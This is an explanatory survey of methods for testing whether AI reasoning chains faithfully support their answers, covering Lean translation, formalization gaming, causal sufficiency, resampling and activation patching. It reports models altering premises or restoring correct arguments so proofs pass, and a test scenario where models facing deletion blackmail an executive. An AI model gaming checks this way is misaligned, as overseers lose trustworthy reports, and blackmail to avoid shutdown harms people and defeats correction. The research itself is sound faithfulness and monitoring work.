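So far the translator has produced only statements. When it also writes the proof, it has another way to hide an error, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show with a cubic. The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra this argument and asked for the same argument in Lean:

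- The roots are −1, which counts twice, and 1, which counts once.
- Hence p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)².
- Both factors are nonnegative, so p(x) is too.

The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The one in the user's argument gives −1 at x = 0, where p is 1, and its factor x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The model returned a Lean proof with the correct roots, and Lean accepted it. This shows that the theorem is true, but the user's argument is still wrong.

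The Lean proof can also differ from the written argument when the written argument is correct. For example, the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is never negative when A is a real symmetric matrix. The written proof first changes coordinates so that A has zeros off the diagonal. The Lean proof skips this step and uses aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ to show that the sum consists of the squares aᵢⱼ². Both proofs are correct, but Lean has not checked the change of coordinates.

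Bastounis and colleagues attribute such cases to the procedure. The model drafts a Lean proof using the written proof as a guide, submits it, and revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean checks only whether the draft proves the theorem. If the written argument is wrong, the model has to find a different one to finish.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time. It released the proof as both a written paper and Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found places where they differ.

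One is a lemma about functions F on a two-dimensional torus, which is a square with opposite edges joined. An operator N takes a function's rate of change in one fixed direction, and N⁻¹ undoes this. The lemma bounds the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F by a constant times the size of F and its derivatives, up to order m + 4 in the paper and m + 5 in the Lean code.

The extra derivative comes from a different calculation. One can write F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave of frequency k has size at most about |k|^−(m+4). Taking m derivatives multiplies this by up to |k|^m, and undoing N multiplies it by at most about |k|. That leaves |k|⁻³, which has a finite sum over all frequencies in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses an auxiliary result that requires |k|⁻⁴ at the end, so it must assume one more derivative of F, which makes its estimate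 weaker than the printed one. This does not suggest that the printed lemma is false, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that it is.

The other difference concerns an integral that involves the pressure, in a lemma about whether two solutions must coincide. The paper bounds the integral using only the size of the difference between the two velocities, citing a textbook theorem about the operators that recover pressure from velocity. The Lean proof avoids that theorem and uses an inequality that involves the gradient, so its bound also depends on how steeply the difference varies. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment rather than almost every moment.

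OpenAI describes the code as "Lean 4 formalizations of the results presented in" the paper. That is accurate for the main theorem, which is proved in Lean. But Lean has not checked the written argument, and the steps it accepted may be different. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore this difference, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether a model's written steps entail its answer.

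### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can solve the translation problem in general. They compare it with the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

Their example is an imaginary textbook whose author lists all polynomials with integer coefficients in a given number of variables. The author picks one of them, p, and defines n* as the smallest natural number n for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n* + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if n* exists. The argument then runs as follows:

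1. If n* does not exist, then r is undefined, and no translation that Lean accepts can be faithful to the remark.
2. A trustworthy translator always responds, either with a faithful translation or with a report that none is possible.
3. It must therefore determine, for every polynomial on the list, whether n* exists.
4. Equations with nine unknowns can encode any question about whether a program halts. This follows from the work that settled Hilbert's tenth problem. Whether n* exists can therefore encode whether a given program runs forever on at least one input.
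5. No program can settle that in every case, even with the help of a device that solves the halting problem. The device handles one input at a time, and there are infinitely many.
6. Definitions with more layers of "for every" and "there is" lead to still harder questions, without limit.

The computability theory in the later premises is sound. The first two are where the argument is open to challenge.

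Against the first, a translator can write down what the text takes for granted: "there is a smallest such n, and for that n the equation about r holds." If n* does not exist, this statement is false, as it should be for a defective text. The translator can write it without knowing whether n* exists. The prover then has to determine that, and if it can't, the check is inconclusive but the translation is still faithful.

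The second premise requires a translator that gives a definite response for every text. Even if no such translator exists, particular texts can still be checked. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, for example, Bastounis and colleagues point out that x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution, so n* does not exist. Their theorem does not rule out a translator that sometimes reports that it cannot tell, and they accept that a trustworthy one would have to do so. Similarly, no program can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof, but automated provers still find a great many proofs.

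They also consider a translator that keeps trying until Lean accepts something, and here their objection is strong. Lean's standard operation for finding the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses it for x₁ + x₂ − n makes n* equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the remark even though it is about a number that does not exist. This is a good reason to distrust acceptance as a test and to make translators state existence claims explicitly, but it does not show that a better test is impossible.

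Bastounis and colleagues call this problem "ambiguity", which can also mislead. The textbook remark has only one reading, but its presupposition may be false. Ordinary ambiguity, such as whether "either … or" allows both, concerns what the writer meant, and the theorem does not address it. Only measurement can show how often translators make mistakes on ordinary texts.

### How compiler feedback removes errors

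*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) provides such a measurement for a system that checks proofs for a university linear algebra course. The system translates each step into a Lean statement, tries to prove it, and turns the result back into English for the student. It processed 137 proofs in sessions with 23 students, and experts on the course material compared the students' writing with the Lean code.

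| Steps as the student wrote them | Total | Unfaithfully handled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,038 | 18 | 1.7% |
| Incorrect | 117 | 22 | 18.8% |

The failure rate over both groups is 3.5%, but the system was about eleven times as likely to mishandle an incorrect step as a correct one. This matters because a checker has to catch the incorrect steps. An evaluation on correct proofs alone would have missed most of the problem.

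Twelve of the 40 failures came from compiler feedback. For example, a student might leave out a transpose and so multiply two matrices whose dimensions don't match. Lean rejects the translated step, the system passes the error message to the language model, and the model revises the statement until Lean accepts it, adding the missing transpose. This happened even though the prompt instructed the model to preserve the student's meaning when it was wrong.

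An instruction can't fully solve this, because Lean rejects a product of mismatched matrices as malformed code rather than treating it as a false statement. A direct translation therefore gives a prover nothing to refute, and the loop can succeed only by changing what the student wrote. A safer design would stop and report the mismatch as a possible error in the step, but it would raise false alarms, because Lean also rejects code when the translator makes a mistake.

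The other common cause was vague wording, which the system sometimes turned into a stronger claim than the student intended. In one other case, an incorrect step passed because the system classified it as a restatement of something already known, and it did not check restatements.

Students could notice many of these failures without reading Lean. They saw an English version of each Lean statement, written by a model that had not seen their proof. Their judgments matched the experts' on 87% of the faithful translations and 83% of the unfaithful ones. However, the students knew what they had meant in their proofs. Someone reading a model's chain of thought can compare it with the English version of the Lean, but has to guess what a vague step was intended to mean.

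### When one model controls both the premises and the proof

If a model writes the premises as well as the proof, it could change the premises until the proof goes through. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for this behaviour, which they call formalization gaming. They count an unfaithful translation as gaming if it allows a proof that a faithful translation would not, whether or not the model intended this.

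One study gave two models from 2025, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, 303 problems in which a conclusion is true, false or uncertain given some English premises. In the single-pass conditions, the model wrote the premises, conclusion and proof together in Lean. In one condition, it chose its answer. In another, it was told to prove the conclusion true in one run and false in a separate run, or else to report failure. A third condition added a hint that a literal translation might not be sufficient. Unless the original premises contradict each other, faithful translations allow at most one of these opposite proofs, so if the model produces both, a translation may be unfaithful.

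The models mostly gave up rather than force a proof. When free to choose, they answered "uncertain" on 27% to 43% of the problems, and 94% to 98% of their definite answers were right. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, examined 124 wrong answers from the single-pass conditions and judged the translation faithful in 95 of them. About 35% of the errors with the hint (17 cases) involved an unfaithful translation, compared with 16% without it (12 cases), but these counts are small.

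In a two-stage condition, the model first wrote the premises and conclusion in Lean, and a second call had to prove the conclusion without changing either. GPT-5 added premises of its own in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues examined 105 of these additions, and in 59 the new premise was the conclusion itself. On problems where GPT-5 added premises in some runs but not others, the runs with additions had taken more attempts, which suggests that it added them after a proof had failed. DeepSeek-R1 almost never altered the first-stage text, and its errors arose earlier, when it translated the problem into Lean.

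One problem shows both patterns. The premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. Deriving the conclusion requires a rule linking a place to the event held there. GPT-5 kept the two claims distinct, could not derive the conclusion, and added it as a premise. It then answered "uncertain", although the Lean file contained a valid proof, so a pipeline that recorded only Lean's result would have recorded "true". DeepSeek-R1 translated both claims into the same formula. It wrote in its reasoning that this reading would make the theorem trivial, but used it anyway.

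A program can catch GPT-5's changes to the premises by comparing them before and after the proof. DeepSeek-R1's output is consistent from start to finish, so it can only be checked against the English, and the model acting as judge missed the mismatch. The judge also missed a case in which the formal version turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores. The finding of no systematic gaming therefore covers only gaming that these methods can detect.

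Meta's attempt to formalize 26 mathematics textbooks gives another reason to be cautious about AI judges. The project relied mainly on other AI systems to assess the translations. Meta reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalized, but Bastounis and colleagues recount that a Lean user who then examined the book could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error.

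### Translating the formula back

Some researchers try to detect bad translations without relying on a judge. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tested a round trip on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A language model translates a rule into a formula. A second call translates the formula back into English, and a third, given only the new English, writes another formula. Z3 then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent by searching for a situation in which they differ.

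When the formulas differ, a language model looks for the stage that went wrong, and the system redoes the work from there, up to three times. The formulas agreed for 45% to 67% of the rules before repairs, depending on the model and the body of law, and for 79% to 95% after repairs.

Agreement is weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because the comparison leaves out the original rule. If the second and third translations were perfect, they would reproduce the first formula even if it didn't match the rule. For example, "Charlie qualifies in 2023" could be translated into Qualifies(charlie), then into "Charlie qualifies", then back into Qualifies(charlie). The two formulas agree even though both omit the year.

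Strictly, disagreement shows only that a later translation changed the meaning. It is still evidence about the first translation, because a rule that is hard to translate once tends to be hard every time. The rules that no repair fixed typically had nested conditions, exceptions, or thresholds that depended on something else.

Amrollahi and colleagues checked the method by using a separate model to compare each original rule with its back-translation. The model labelled the pair unrelated or contradictory 1.4 to 2.5 times as often when the formulas disagreed as when they agreed. It still gave one of those labels to about 16% of the rules whose formulas agreed. The model makes mistakes on legal text, so 16% is not the mistranslation rate, but it is too high to treat agreement as proof that a translation is correct.

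The diagnosis of which stage failed also depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-5.2 identified the first translation as the source of the error in 84% of the failed traffic rules when it was told to examine the stages in order, and in 9% without that instruction.

### Separating translation errors from reasoning errors

*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to determine whether a check failed because of the reasoning or because of the translation. The system turns each chain of reasoning into two programs in Prolog, a language for logical rules. It translates the steps directly for the first program, and for the second it restates each step in stricter wording before translating, to bring out hidden assumptions. A component called the Self-Auditor then compares the facts, constraints and claims in the two programs. If they diverge widely, or if a failure disappears after a small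 rewrite that the text allows, the Self-Auditor attributes the failure to the translation. Otherwise it attributes the failure to the reasoning, and the system looks for evidence such as a counterexample.

On 240 hand-checked chains, SymDiag scored 70.7 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. This was better than the alternatives Cui and colleagues tried, and the score fell when they removed the Self-Auditor. The score measures how well the system tells sound chains from flawed ones, not how often it assigns blame correctly. They also report that translation errors fell from 20.1% to almost zero over three rounds of feedback, but this counts only programs with faulty syntax and leaves out programs that run but mean the wrong thing.

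Two translations help most when their errors are independent. Here the same model writes both, so it may misinterpret a sentence the same way twice. The rules for deciding where an error came from can also cause the system to miss a real error in the text. Suppose the text factors the cubic incorrectly, and one program copies that factorization while the other contains the right one. If the Self-Auditor detects the difference, it may classify it as a translation error. If it doesn't, the chain can still pass, because the system accepts a chain whose steps all hold in at least one approved program.

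One could also apply the idea behind FaithformBench to a single chain by breaking each step on purpose, translating both versions, and checking whether the translation of the broken one is still provable. If it is, and the break really made the step invalid, the translator can't be trusted on that step. The test needs only a second translation and a prover, not a reference translation or a judge of meaning. It would catch a translator that restores the right factorization of the cubic. It would also catch the missing year if the break changed 2023 to 2030, but not if it changed Charlie's age.

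## Whether the written steps are enough to make the model give the answer

Logical checks can't show whether the steps are causally sufficient, meaning that the model gives the answer with them and not without them. Testing this requires running the model many times, because it chooses its words partly at random. The results are probabilities that have exact definitions in the theory of cause and effect.

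### The probabilities of sufficiency and necessity

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined two probabilities for a cause and an outcome that each either occur or don't. Here x and y mean that the cause and the outcome occur, and x′ and y′ mean that they don't.

- **Probability of sufficiency:** PS = P(y_x | x′, y′). Among cases where neither occurred, this is the probability that the outcome would have occurred if we had introduced the cause.
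- **Probability of necessity:** PN = P(y′_x′ | x, y). Among cases where both occurred, this is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred if we had removed the cause.

The vertical bar means "given that", and the subscript marks what we change.

*Does Reasoning Emerge?* (González and Nori, 2024) illustrates PN and PS with the whole numbers from 1 to 400. The cause is divisibility by 3 and the outcome is divisibility by 6. No number is divisible by 6 without being divisible by 3, so PN is 1. PS concerns the 267 numbers divisible by neither 3 nor 6. If each became divisible by 3 but stayed even or odd, the 134 even ones would become divisible by 6, so PS is 134/267, or about 0.5.

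Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, apply both ideas to written steps. For a whole chain they define

PS(S, q) = P(A_do(S) = y | A ≠ y, S̄, q)

Here q is the question, S is the chain, A is the model's answer and y is now the correct answer. S̄ is the reasoning in the original run, which was wrong or missing. The notation do(S) means that the investigator puts S in place instead of waiting for the model to write it. For a single step, number t in the chain, they define

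PN(S, s̄ₜ, q) = P(A_do(s₍<t₎, s̄ₜ, s′₍>t₎) ≠ y | A = y, S, q)

The steps before t (s₍<t₎) stay the same, an incorrect version s̄ₜ replaces step t, and the model writes new steps from there (s′₍>t₎). To study why a model gave a particular answer, right or wrong, one can set y to that answer instead of the correct one.

An invented example shows how to calculate PS and PN. A model attempts a problem 100 times without the chain and gets it wrong 60 times. With the chain, it gets 54 of those 60 trials right, so PS is 54/60 = 0.9. To calculate a step's PN, we start with 100 trials that the model gets right with the chain, replace the step with an incorrect one, and let the model continue. If 30 trials then go wrong, the step's PN is 0.3. As with Charlie's altered age, the model may have recalculated the step in the other 70, so a low PN doesn't show that it ignored the step in the original run.

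The example assumes that we can see the same trial with and without the chain. In practice we usually have only totals, such as 40 right answers out of 100 without the chain and 94 with it. Suppose the chain never turns a right answer into a wrong one, an assumption called monotonicity. Then the 40 stay right and the chain must have corrected 54 of the other 60, so PS is 54/60, or 0.9 again. If the chain makes some of those 40 wrong, it must have corrected more than 54 of the other 60 to reach the same total. Without assuming monotonicity, we therefore know only that PS lies between 0.9 and 1.

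Yu and colleagues estimate the probability of sufficiency (PS) more crudely than they define it. They set PS to 1 if the chain leads to the correct answer and to 0 if it doesn't. One success doesn't show whether a chain always works or works 94% of the time. The score also omits the definition's condition that the model fails without the chain, so a chain that has no effect on the answer can score 1.

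To estimate a step's necessity, a language model writes a replacement with a different meaning and continues the reasoning from there several times. Another model grades each continuation for coherence and logic, and the score is 1 minus the average grade. The definition of necessity calls for an incorrect replacement, but the model may write a correct one. Clumsy continuations can also make the original step look necessary even if they reach the right answer.

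Yu and colleagues then deleted steps with low scores. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this shortened DeepSeek-R1's average chain from 29.7 steps to 6.1, while accuracy rose from 93.2% to 97.6%. The procedure uses the answer key, so the gain in accuracy is hard to interpret, but the shorter chains show how much of the text the model didn't need to reach its answer.

### Sufficient for the model but not for the argument

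When a prompt consists of a question followed only by the line "so the answer is 7", a model will often answer 7. If it would not have given that answer without the line, the line is causally sufficient. But the line does not support the answer, because it contains nothing from which a checker could derive 7.

Written steps can logically entail an answer without making the model give it. For example, a small model might be given a valid forty-line proof that a number is prime, fail to follow it, and answer that the number is not prime. The proof is valid regardless of which model reads it, but causal sufficiency depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings, so the same text can be sufficient for one model and not for another.

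Real chains of reasoning contain many lines that only state the answer, because a model often states its answer, checks it and states it again. Any test that includes these lines may measure only the model's ability to copy.

### Forcing an answer from some of the steps

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, looked for the smallest set of steps from which a model could still get the right answer. They tested five open models on two sets of mathematics problems, HARP and MATH-500. After a subset of steps, they added words such as "So the answer is" and made the model complete the sentence, a technique called forced answering. They counted a subset as sufficient if at least four of five completions were correct. They kept only problems that the model got wrong at least four times out of five without any reasoning,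 a condition missing from Yu and colleagues' estimate.

Before the search, they removed what they call shortcut steps. A step is a shortcut if it meets any of these criteria:

- It is enough by itself to produce the correct answer in at least four of five completions.
- It contains the correct answer in the box that models use to mark a final result.
- It announces an answer directly, as in "Therefore, the answer is …".

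A second safeguard, attainability, excludes subsets that the model would be very unlikely to write. It uses perplexity (PPL), which is higher the less probable a text is according to the model's own predictions:

attainability = 1 − (PPL of subset − PPL of full chain) / (PPL of immediate answer − PPL of full chain)

A subset of the steps scores 1 if it makes the answer as probable as the full chain does, and 0 if the answer is only as probable as it is without any steps. The threshold was 0.8.

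The researchers then took the shortest opening stretch of the chain that passed both tests and deleted steps from it one at a time, as long as the rest still passed. They tried three ways of choosing what to delete first: at random, by asking the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro which steps mattered least, and by using gradients. A gradient here measures how strongly a small change in the numbers representing one step would affect the probabilities of the words in later steps. The table shows the results for HARP. Its first percentage column is calculated from the researchers' counts, and the others give the share of the opening stretch that remained after the deletions.

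| Model | Correct chains still sufficient without shortcuts | Core, random order | Core, Gemini's ranking | Core, gradient ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68% | 26.2% | 31.7% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 33% | 29.7% | 41.0% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 33% | 29.2% | 41.4% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 34% | 32.1% | 40.7% | 28.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 43% | 24.1% | 35.3% | 26.3% |

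For the three DeepSeek models, about two thirds of the correct chains stopped being sufficient once the shortcuts were removed. The remaining steps may still contain real reasoning, because the first criterion removes both bare announcements of the answer and the last line of a real calculation, such as "so the area is 3 × 4", which also reveals the answer.

In the chains that survived, roughly a quarter of the steps in the opening stretch were enough for the model to give the answer. Random deletion removed almost as many steps as deletion guided by gradients, and on OLMo it removed more, so most of the reduction comes from redundancy in the chains rather than from careful selection. Deletion guided by Gemini's ranking left more steps than random deletion for every model on both sets of problems. Gemini ranked the steps by their role in the argument, which seems to be a poor guide to which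 steps the model needs to answer.

The labels on individual steps also look odd if one reads the steps as parts of a proof. "Let's compute vectors" was labeled important, and "13/9 = 52/36" was labeled removable. A core can leave out premises because the model can work them out internally when it has to answer. Nikankin and colleagues also trained probes on the models' activations to tell important steps from removable ones. The probes were right at least 80% of the time, using only the text up to and including the step, whereas Gemini was right at most 60% of the time.

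### Early tests that cut and corrupted the text

Forced answering goes back at least to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, who tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its chains averaged only four sentences. They changed the chains in four ways:

- **Truncation.** Cut the chain after each sentence and ask for an answer.
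- **Added mistakes.** Replace one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue.
- **Filler.** Replace the whole chain with a row of dots.
- **Paraphrase.** Reword the beginning of the chain and let the model continue.

The table gives results for four of the question sets. The truncation and mistake scores are, roughly, the share of cases where the answer differed from the original, averaged over the positions at which the reasoning was changed.

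| Questions | Truncation score | Mistake score | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer however the chain was altered. On LogiQA, the chain often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so a chain can have a large effect without being a good argument. On HellaSwag, accuracy fell when the model wrote steps first, so the chain must have turned some right answers into wrong ones, which violates monotonicity.

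Dots did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the benefit of a chain did not come merely from the extra computation that a longer text allows. Paraphrasing made little difference, so the benefit probably didn't depend on information hidden in the exact wording. Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes and found that, on seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did. Larger models can answer more questions without writing anything, so a smaller model may need a chain that a larger one does not.

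One of their examples shows how far an answer can drift from the steps that caused it. The question says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, and asks what percentage own at least four. The correct choice is 7.2%. After the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, the model worked out 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67%. The altered step changed the answer, but the steps entail 6% and contradict the answer the model gave. (Lanham and colleagues say the model chose the option closest to 6%, but 7.2% is slightly closer.)

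Researchers still use these tests in revised forms. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain with a single "..." because a long row of dots gives less reliable results. The score is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. This measures whether the model needed the chain, not whether the chain would be enough in another context. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check what any of the four tests had measured, because they had no independent way to observe the model's internal process.

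### Resampling a sentence instead of cutting the text

Forced answering undervalues steps whose effect comes later. If a model writes "Let me check each condition for Charlie" and then has to answer immediately, the sentence doesn't help, but it may lead a model that can continue to check whether Bob is Charlie's parent.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore let the model finish. They studied 20 chains, averaging 144 sentences, that a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model wrote for ten hard mathematics problems. For each sentence Sᵢ, they ran the model 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence Tᵢ in its place. They then kept only the runs in which the new sentence meant something different, since a reworded copy shows nothing about the effect of leaving the original out. The importance of the sentence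 is

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Here p(A) is the distribution of final answers with the original sentence, and p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) is the distribution with a different sentence in its place. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was on course to answer 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and its chance of reaching the right answer rose sharply. Forced answering did not detect this rise because the model had not yet done any of the conversion.

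The two methods also rank kinds of sentence differently. Forced answering gives the highest scores to calculations, while resampling gives them to planning sentences and to those in which the model doubts or reverses an earlier step. A solver would not need a plan, because a plan is not a premise. A calculation may be essential to the argument but score low under resampling because the model would have done it a few sentences later anyway. The evidence comes mainly from one model and from problems it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, where a single sentence can change the outcome most.

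### Would the model ever have written that?

Many of these tests show the model text it would probably never have produced. If an investigator inserts "Charlie is over 21" after the model has correctly worked out that he is at most 18, the sentence may have no effect because it contradicts the earlier reasoning. In that case, an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the original step mattered. Removing sentences can cause the same problem, which is why Nikankin and colleagues added the attainability requirement.

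*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences inserted into a model's reasoning with sentences the model generated itself at the same point. In the test scenario, an executive is about to wipe a model that handles the company's email. The model learns this and finds evidence that the executive is having an affair, and some models respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences expressing thoughts such as doubt or ethical concern, which they wrote themselves or took from other models or from the same model in a different context. These mostly had little effect on the blackmail rate. The researchers then had the model continue from the same point many times and picked continuations that expressed the intended thought. For some kinds of sentence, these continuations eliminated blackmail entirely.

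The immediate effects differed less. The model ignored 11% of the resampled sentences and 24% to 28% of the others, but it changed its plan at similar rates, after 67% of the resampled sentences and 62% to 65% of the others. A model receives only text, so a handwritten sentence would have the same effect as an identical sampled one. Handwritten and resampled sentences differ in their wording and in how well they fit the context. A resampled sentence may also say more than "doubt", and part of its effect may come from that extra content.

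Resampling also helps when a model restores an idea the investigator removed. Macar and colleagues resampled until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the rest of the chain, then measured the change in the final response. In reasoning that ended in blackmail, statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts. Removing them made almost no difference, so the model's stated reason for the blackmail apparently did not lead to it. Removing sentences that set out a plan had more effect.

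Resampling takes a lot of compute. At 100 continuations per sentence, a chain of 144 sentences needs 14,400 continuations. It also can't always replace handwritten edits. If a model almost always writes the same step, resampling finds no alternative to compare it with, and testing whether a model would detect a false step may require inserting one that it would never write.

An investigator can test whether a whole chain is causally sufficient for an answer by keeping its text fixed and changing the prompt. Macar and colleagues did this with 40 multiple-choice problems where a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", had made a model more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each problem, they took a chain that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by longer and longer portions of the chain, and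 sampled 100 completions from each point. The more of the chain the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence caused most of it.

The hint had evidently influenced many small choices in the text, and the text passed on that influence even in a prompt without the hint. This is good evidence that the written steps helped produce the answer, even though the answer was wrong. But in the original run, the model could also have used the hint directly when it answered, and tests that patch activations do not always agree with tests that edit the text.

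## Whether the model's computation passes through the written steps

Editing the text of a written step tests only indirectly whether the model used the step's content to reach its answer. Activation patching changes the numbers the model computed from the text without changing the text itself.

### How activation patching works

Suppose a model writes that Charlie, born in 2005, is at most 18 in 2023, and answers that he qualifies for benefits. To test whether the model used the written age, an investigator runs it again with the birth year in the question changed to 1995. The model now writes "at most 28" and answers no. The investigator saves the activations at the number 28 in one layer, say the eighth. The investigator then reruns the model on the original question and written reasoning, replaces the layer 8 activations at the number 18 with the saved ones, and lets the model continue.

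If the answer changes to "no", the content at that position can affect the answer. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, as with text edits, because the model may have worked out the age again from the birth year.

This patch makes a correct run fail. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes the reverse, copying activations from a successful run into a failing one. If this restores the right answer, the copied activations carry information the model needs for the task.

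The choice of layer can change the result. The patched numbers reach later tokens only in layer 9 and above, and in the lower layers those tokens still receive the original ones. If the model has already picked up the age in those lower layers, the patch has no effect, even though the answer depended on the written step.

The investigator also has to decide how much to replace. Each layer's attention consists of several units, called heads, that work in parallel. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) replaced the output of one head at a time in a very small model. This hardly moved its answers towards those it gave with written reasoning, and they had to replace many heads together to get a larger effect. If replacing a small part of the computation doesn't change the answer, that is therefore weak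 evidence that the model doesn't use a written step.

### A lookup task with a predictable wrong answer

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) designed a task in which a successful patch should produce one particular wrong answer. Each of their 250 problems lists facts of the form "The r of X is Y". The model has to follow a series of two to six facts, called hops, writing the name it reaches at each hop and then the answer. The names are invented, so the model can't know the facts from training.

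Here is a made-up problem with two hops:

- The mentor of Dalvo is Prin.
- The rival of Prin is Sotka.
- The rival of Grun is Meleb.

The model is asked, "Who is the rival of Dalvo's mentor?" It should write "Prin" for step 1 and "Sotka" for step 2, and answer "Sotka". To test step 1, the investigator changes the first fact so that Dalvo's mentor is Grun. The model then writes "Grun" for step 1 and "Meleb" for step 2, and answers "Meleb". The investigator saves the activations at "Grun" in step 1, then reruns the model with the original facts, replacing the activations at "Prin" in step 1 with the saved ones.

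Prin still appears in both the written step and the list of facts. If the model relies on the activations at step 1, it will look up Grun's rival and answer "Meleb". If it ignores them, it will answer "Sotka". Any other answer means the patch disrupted the computation without making the model use the new name.

The third fact is not needed to answer the original question. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane included such facts so that the model could look up the alternative answer, and they used a program to confirm that the original and alternative answers all followed from the text. They kept only runs in which the model had answered correctly in the required format, which left 224 of the 250 problems for Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and 120 for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

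The table shows how often Qwen3-4B's answer changed to the predicted one.

| What the researchers changed | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Activations at the written step (layer 8) | 76.9% |
| Activations at a random position outside the step | 11.3% |
| Activations at the fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Activations after the model had answered | 0% |
| The name in the written step itself | 88.2% |

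By this test, the answer depended on about three quarters of the written steps. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also patched the fact in the prompt, which was meant to give the highest rate they could expect. They report that patching written steps reached about 96% of that ceiling, but their printed rates give 93%. Text edits exceeded the ceiling, so it is only a rough benchmark.

About a quarter of the steps are the last in their problem. These steps name the answer, so a successful patch there shows only that the model copies its last line. But a patch that fails to produce the predicted answer doesn't show that the model ignored the step. Up to 19% of patches to written steps led to some other wrong answer, which suggests that the model was using that position but could not complete the lookup with the substituted numbers.

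### Why a predicted answer is better evidence than a drop in accuracy

A drop in accuracy shows only that the patched activations mattered in some way, because damage to almost any part of a computation can make the answer wrong. In the example, a model that carries "Grun" into the next lookup should answer "Meleb", while a disrupted model might name anyone on the list.

The controls test the main alternative explanations. Putting the same activations at a random position produced the predicted answer only 11.3% of the time, though it should have worked nearly as well if general damage were the cause. Patching after the answer never produced the predicted answer, though it might have if the procedure were at fault. To check whether the model repeats any inserted name, the researchers inserted a name from a different problem that was absent from the current list. The model gave that name as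 its answer in only 1% to 15% of cases.

The prediction is possible because each problem has an exact derivation, so when one fact changes, the new fact and the remaining ones determine the new answer. Ordinary reasoning is seldom this exact. In Charlie's case, patching in an age of 28 should produce the answer "no", but with only two possible answers, a model that the patch merely disrupted might well output "no" too. The test would be more informative if the question asked for something with many possible values, such as the amount of Charlie's benefit.

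### Written steps that seem to have no effect

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, measured damage instead. They ran a model on a question with written reasoning and on the same question without it. They then copied activations from the run without reasoning into the positions of the written steps, and measured how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell. For comparison, they patched the same number of random positions outside the steps. With D for the size of each fall, their index for a layer is

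index = (D_steps − D_other) / (D_steps + D_other)

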